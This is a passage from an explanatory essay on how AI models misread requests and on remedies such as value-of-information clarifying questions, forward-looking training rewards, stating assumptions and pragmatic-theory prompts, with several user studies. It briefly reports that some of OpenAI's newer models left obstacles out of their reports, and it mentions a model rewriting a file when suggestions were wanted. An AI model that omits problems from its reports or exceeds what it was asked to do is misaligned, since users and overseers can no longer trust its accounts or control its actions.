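where b is what the model currently believes the user wants, b_y is what it would believe after answer y, V is the expected value of the best action given a belief, and c is the cost of asking. The model asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a value above zero. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) explains people's choices in a similar way, by how much they expect to regret acting without knowing more.

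How much a wrong guess costs depends heavily on whether the user catches it. Take the week's dinners that a model planned for one person when the user cooks for four. If she spots the mistake, she spends two minutes correcting it. If she doesn't, she finds out while cooking, and another trip to the shop takes 40 minutes. If p is the chance that the guess is wrong and d is the chance that she notices, guessing costs her on average

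p × [2d + 40(1 − d)] minutes

Suppose answering a question takes the user half a minute and always makes clear what she meant. If p is 20% and she is certain to notice a mistake, guessing loses 0.4 minutes on average, so the model should guess. If she would notice only half the time, the average loss rises to 4.2 minutes and the model should ask.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, a method for deciding whether to ask the user a clarifying question. A language model lists several things the user might want and weighs them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question and scores the reply it could give afterwards. If the user will be able to correct a bad reply, it simulates the correction too. REVOIR asks the question only if asking scores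 higher than replying right away.

Uncertainty alone is a poor reason to ask a clarifying question, because some of it makes no difference to the answer. On ambiguous factual questions, with GPT-5.4 mini as the underlying model, methods that asked to reduce uncertainty gave about equally correct answers when the first answer was final, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions. Models that had to decide whether to ask seldom did, and they asked less at higher reasoning effort.

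In a second test, an agent cooked for simulated people with preferences such as non-dairy milk. Without examples to learn from, REVOIR satisfied about 50% of the preferences, nearly the same as an agent that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions. With examples of other people's preferences, it reached 56% to 59%. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions reached 44%.

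All the users in these tests were simulated. In the version with corrections, the user was supposed to correct any answer that missed what she wanted, which amounts to setting d at 1. REVOIR sensibly asked less often in this version, but the same policy would ask too little with a real user who doesn't notice the mistake. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tried an inattentive simulated user and found the method reasonably robust, though they say tests with real users are still needed.

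### Training models to look ahead

Developers can also change what they reward. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with rewards that depend on what happens later in the conversation. For each possible reply, a second model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reward for the reply is the average score of these continuations:

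score = S − min(λT, 1) + J

S measures success at the task, T is the amount of text in the conversation, λ sets the penalty for length, and J is another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. A question can therefore lead to a high reward if it improves the result, but a series of pointless questions should reduce the reward.

In one example, a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. The original model wrote one that also converted the text to lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. The trained model asked about the user's preferences first. The reply that guessed scored higher on a conventional helpfulness measure, but the question scored higher on the forward-looking reward. This is good evidence for the suspicion that rating single replies discourages questions. In a broader comparison on document editing, forward-looking rewards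 also produced better results than rewards for the immediate reply.

The gains on simulated tasks were moderate. The share of programs that passed their tests rose from 9.3% to 13.0%, and the share of hard maths problems answered correctly from 11.0% to 16.5%. Just telling the original model to ask questions raised these shares to 11.0% and 12.5%.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants: the original model, the same model with an instruction to ask questions, or the trained model. People who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those who used the original. They also took 15.6% less time than those who used the instructed model, which implies that the instruction made the work about 6% slower. One participant complained that the instructed model "asked me the same questions over and over". A participant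 who used the trained model said it also asked for information they had already given.

The trained model still asked too often when nothing was unclear. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 15% for GPT-4o, but also on 28% of the clear ones, compared with 4%. If 100 of 1,000 requests were ambiguous, the trained model would, at these rates, ask for clarification on about 53 of the ambiguous requests and about 250 of the clear ones, so more than four in five of its questions would be unnecessary. Training a model to ask more is therefore not enough. It is harder to forecast which requests need a question. The forecasting model that Shaikh and colleagues built for their RIFTS benchmark helped a small model with this, but its predictions were only modestly better than chance.

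### Do people check less after answering questions?

Clarifying questions also affect the user. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock, planning a trip or finding a flat. Each person handled three of six scenarios. Half of the participants got a recommendation straight away, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences.

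Every scenario set three firm requirements. In the smart lock scenario, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week. One of the questions might be whether the participant wanted to install the lock herself or have someone do it. Each participant saw one recommendation that met all the requirements and two that each broke one. A faulty recommendation might be a lock that she could install herself, as she wanted, but that would take two weeks to arrive.

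| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty recommendations where the participant named the mistake | 38% | 30% |
| "The assistant understood which requirements and preferences mattered to me" (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
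| Felt need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

The difference in how often people named the mistake could be chance. In the rest of the table, people who answered questions felt better understood, read for less time and accepted the recommendation more often, whether or not it was sound. They were also more satisfied, but their general trust in the assistant did not differ reliably from the other group's.

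Some of the extra acceptance was deserved, because the recommendations matched what participants had just said they wanted. Requests for changes based on personal preference fell from 19% to 11%. Participants became more willing to accept both correct and faulty recommendations, but they didn't become clearly worse at telling them apart. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them.

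People who answered the assistant's questions accepted more faulty recommendations than people who weren't asked any, mainly when the mistake was in a topic the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of the recommendations with a mistake in one of those topics and 43% of those with a mistake elsewhere, close to the 39% accepted by the group without questions. They also named the mistake less often when it was in a topic they had discussed (23%, compared with 37%).

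Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes a topic feel settled. Someone who has just discussed how to install the lock may not go back and check when it will arrive. Alternatively, people may look less closely at a paragraph that reflects their own choice. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the assistant always used the answers it received. In a fair test, the assistant would ask everyone the questions but ignore some participants' answers.

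The decision had no consequences for the participants, and people may check more carefully when their own money is at stake. The researchers wrote the mistakes into the recommendations in advance, so the study doesn't show whether questions reduce the number of mistakes a model makes. The mistakes also broke requirements that the participants could read on the screen, so they were not pragmatic misreadings, but a user needs much the same habit of checking to catch a misreading.

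A rough calculation suggests that good questions are still worthwhile. Suppose one recommendation in ten breaks a requirement in this way. At the rates in the study, asking questions would lead users to accept about 1.3 more faulty recommendations per 100. Users would still end up with fewer uncaught errors overall if the questions prevented more than that number of unnoticed misreadings of similar seriousness. A question that reassures the user without clearing anything up would do harm.

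Zheng and colleagues propose that the assistant check its own work more carefully on topics it has asked about, since users are likely to check those less. It could also tell users which requirements it has checked and which it has assumed.

### Stating the assumed reading

A model can say how it has understood the request as part of its answer, instead of asking first. The dinner plan might begin, "This is for one person." A user who cooks for four then has a chance to notice the mistake before she goes shopping, and a user who cooks for one doesn't have to stop and answer a question.

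The dinner example shows when each approach works best. Suppose the statement takes two seconds to read and raises her chance of noticing a mistake from 50% to 90%. The other times are as before, and the table gives the average time the user loses, in minutes.

| Chance that the guess is wrong | Guess silently | Guess and state the reading | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
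| 20% | 4.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

Having the model state its reading of a request works best when it is usually right, and having it ask works best when it is often wrong. But the advantage depends on the invented figure of 90%. If users skim past the statement, it adds two seconds without preventing anything. The statement also comes too late if the model has already deleted the files.

REVOIR probably comes closest to testing whether stating assumptions helps. It found that asking a clarifying question first often adds nothing when users can easily correct the answer. However, the answers didn't have to state an assumption, and the simulated users were unusually good at noticing mistakes. An experiment like Zheng and colleagues' could add a third group whose recommendation opens with the model's assumptions. This would be particularly useful for learning whether reading a correct assumption about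 one topic makes people careless about the rest, as answering a question seems to.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-5.4 Thinking, introduced in March 2026, could show a plan at the start so that users could redirect it while it worked. A plan is most useful when it includes the choices a user might disagree with. For example, a user who reads "I'll plan seven dinners and write a shopping list" can't tell that the model is planning for one person.

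When a model states how it has read a question, it can also alert the user to something she didn't know to ask. If ChatGPT had told Caldass, "I'm taking this as a question about visas only", she might have wondered whether she needed anything else. Telling her that she also needed an ESTA would have been better still, but a model can state the limits of its answer even when it doesn't know what it has left out.

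### Giving models a theory of pragmatics

An approach that takes fewer resources is to tell a model how people infer implied meanings. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) put a short summary of a theory into the prompt and told the model to use it in its reasoning. One summary covered Grice's cooperative principle and maxims. The other covered relevance theory, Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's later account that hearers look for an interpretation that tells them enough to be worth the effort of working it out.

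Six models answered 520 multiple-choice questions about white lies, indirect requests, irony, metaphor and remarks that break one of Grice's maxims. In one question, a wife points at a full rubbish bag and asks her husband, "Are you going out?" The table compares the two theories with the better of two ordinary prompts, one that requested only an answer and one that told the model to think step by step.

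| Model | Better ordinary prompt | Gricean theory | Relevance theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.7% | 94.0% | 93.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.6% | 77.1% | 77.9% |
| Phi-4 | 78.1% | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 71.7% | 79.6% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.2% | 66.0% | 68.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.1% | 65.6% | 60.4% |

The Gricean summary helped every model, by 3.5 to 9.6 percentage points, and relevance theory helped all but Llama. Sato and colleagues suspect that the Gricean summary did slightly better overall because models have seen more text about Grice's theory, so the result isn't evidence that his theory is better.

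The gains could have come from any impressive-sounding instruction, so the researchers also tried irrelevant and invented theories. In one invented theory, a remark's meaning depends mainly on how far apart the speakers are standing. None of these prompts did better than the full summaries of the real theories. But GPT-4o scored almost the same when the prompt only named the invented theory (90.0%) as when it only named Grice's theory (90.2%). The content of the summary therefore seems to matter, while a name alone may do little more than make the model approach the question differently.

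These tests probably make the method look more useful than it would be in conversation. Most of the questions have a non-literal answer, so a prompt that makes a model look harder for hidden meanings will tend to raise its score. In ordinary use, the same prompt could make the model read a hint into a plain question, which is already a common mistake. A better test would mix the rubbish-bag question with cases where the wife only wants to know whether her husband is going out. All six models are also old, and current ones may benefit less from the method.

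### What developers tell their models to do

Developers also publish guidelines for how their models should behave. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells models to respect the "explicit wording and underlying intent" of instructions. It gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files on it. To avoid such mistakes, it tells models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate".

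The document also says that if a model can't tell whether a message continues the earlier topic or starts a new one, it should lean towards assuming that the earlier context still matters. One guideline in the 2025 Model Spec, listed in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, covers stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions. An August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to the release notes, and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

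Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to avoid misleading people through implicature as well as false statements. The second norm doesn't cover most of the misreadings described so far. A model that answers "no visa" without meaning to mislead hasn't broken a rule against deception, but the user may still miss her flight unless the model also follows a rule about what information to volunteer.

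Rules like these can't specify exactly when a model should ask for clarification, or when it is interpreting a request too liberally, but they give outsiders a standard for judging its behaviour. If Claude rewrites a file when a user only wanted suggestions, Anthropic can't easily defend that as intended.

Little public evidence shows how well models follow these rules. OpenAI states that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic says some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* points out that developers' safety frameworks mostly concern catastrophic risks, while their specifications cover a much wider range of behaviour. A developer can therefore publish a long safety report without showing how often its models misjudge a request.

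Outside researchers can write tests directly from a developer's rules for its models. *SpecEval* (2025) includes an example based on OpenAI's guideline against false hope. A student who keeps failing asks for a message guaranteeing success as long as they stay hopeful, and the model writes one. A similar test for misreadings would need users who could say what they had meant, since it is hard to tell from the words alone whether a model followed a rule about intent.

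In two of OpenAI's own tests, the models it released in November 2026 were more likely than an earlier model to leave obstacles out of their reports, although OpenAI had published its rules for agents more than a year before. This is a reason to doubt that general training is enough. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent helped a good deal, so a specific instruction at the time of the task may work even where general training has fallen short.

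### What users can do

Users can ask a model to restate a request before it starts work, but this only helps if the restatement contains something they could disagree with. If a user asks for a week of dinners, "You want a week's dinners" just repeats the request. Asking "What are you assuming that I haven't told you?" works better because it can prompt the model to mention that it is planning for one person, though the user still has to read the answer closely.

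Explaining the purpose of a request may be easier. Caldass could have written, "We have Spanish passports and are flying to Puerto Rico. What do we need in order to board?" She wouldn't have had to know that the ESTA existed. Hota and Jokinen found that people preferred replies from models that had information about the kind of purpose behind a message, which gives this advice some support. Background details help less reliably, since two models in the medical trial wrote mostly about an incidental detail.

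Checking sources helps catch false statements, but it can miss a misreading. In Zheng and colleagues' study, participants opened a source for 46% of the recommendations when the assistant hadn't asked questions and for 37% when it had, a difference that could be due to chance. Opening the sources would not have exposed the planted mistakes, because the recommendations reported their sources accurately. The lock, for example, did take two weeks to arrive. To spot the mistakes, participants had to compare the recommendations with their own requirements.

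Sources might even discourage useful follow-up questions. Zheng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which sources helped people reject wrong answers but also made them less willing to ask further questions. Verification tools like the one in the Penn State study have a similar limit: they can show whether a claim is true, but not whether it answers the question the user meant to ask. Before acting on an important answer, a user can ask, "Is there anything else I need to do?" This takes only a few seconds and works for both visa questions and an agent's report on finished work.

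### Do explicit answers bury what matters?

Most of these remedies add words, and extra words can hide the important ones, as in the ChatGPT reply that asked about medical conditions only after a long list of advice.

A fully explicit answer can also cause new misreadings. By the maxim of Quantity, a reader expects a writer to mention only what matters. If a model lists every permit a traveller might need, she may think she needs them all. If it adds the same warning to every answer, she learns nothing from it and stops reading it, even when it matters.

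The objection is a strong argument against making everything explicit, but the remedies don't require that. "No visa, but you each need an ESTA" is six words longer than "No visa". The 23-word generator answer in Cahyono's tests still had room for a warning. A model needs a way to choose the few facts or assumptions that would change what the user does next, and it should put them first.

Asking a question can also shorten a conversation. In CollabLLM's simulated document task, the trained model wrote about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per conversation, compared with about 2,490 for the original model, because users had less unsuitable text to correct. CollabLLM's reward included a penalty for length, and REVOIR also penalizes messages over a word limit.

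According to OpenAI's 2026 release notes, one update to ChatGPT made it put the most important information first more reliably, another reduced unnecessary caveats, and a third shortened overly long replies. Putting important information first should reduce misreadings, but cutting caveats could reduce or increase them. Removing routine disclaimers makes the remaining warnings easier to see, but if the model also drops "I haven't checked the opening hours", the user may assume that the pharmacy is open.
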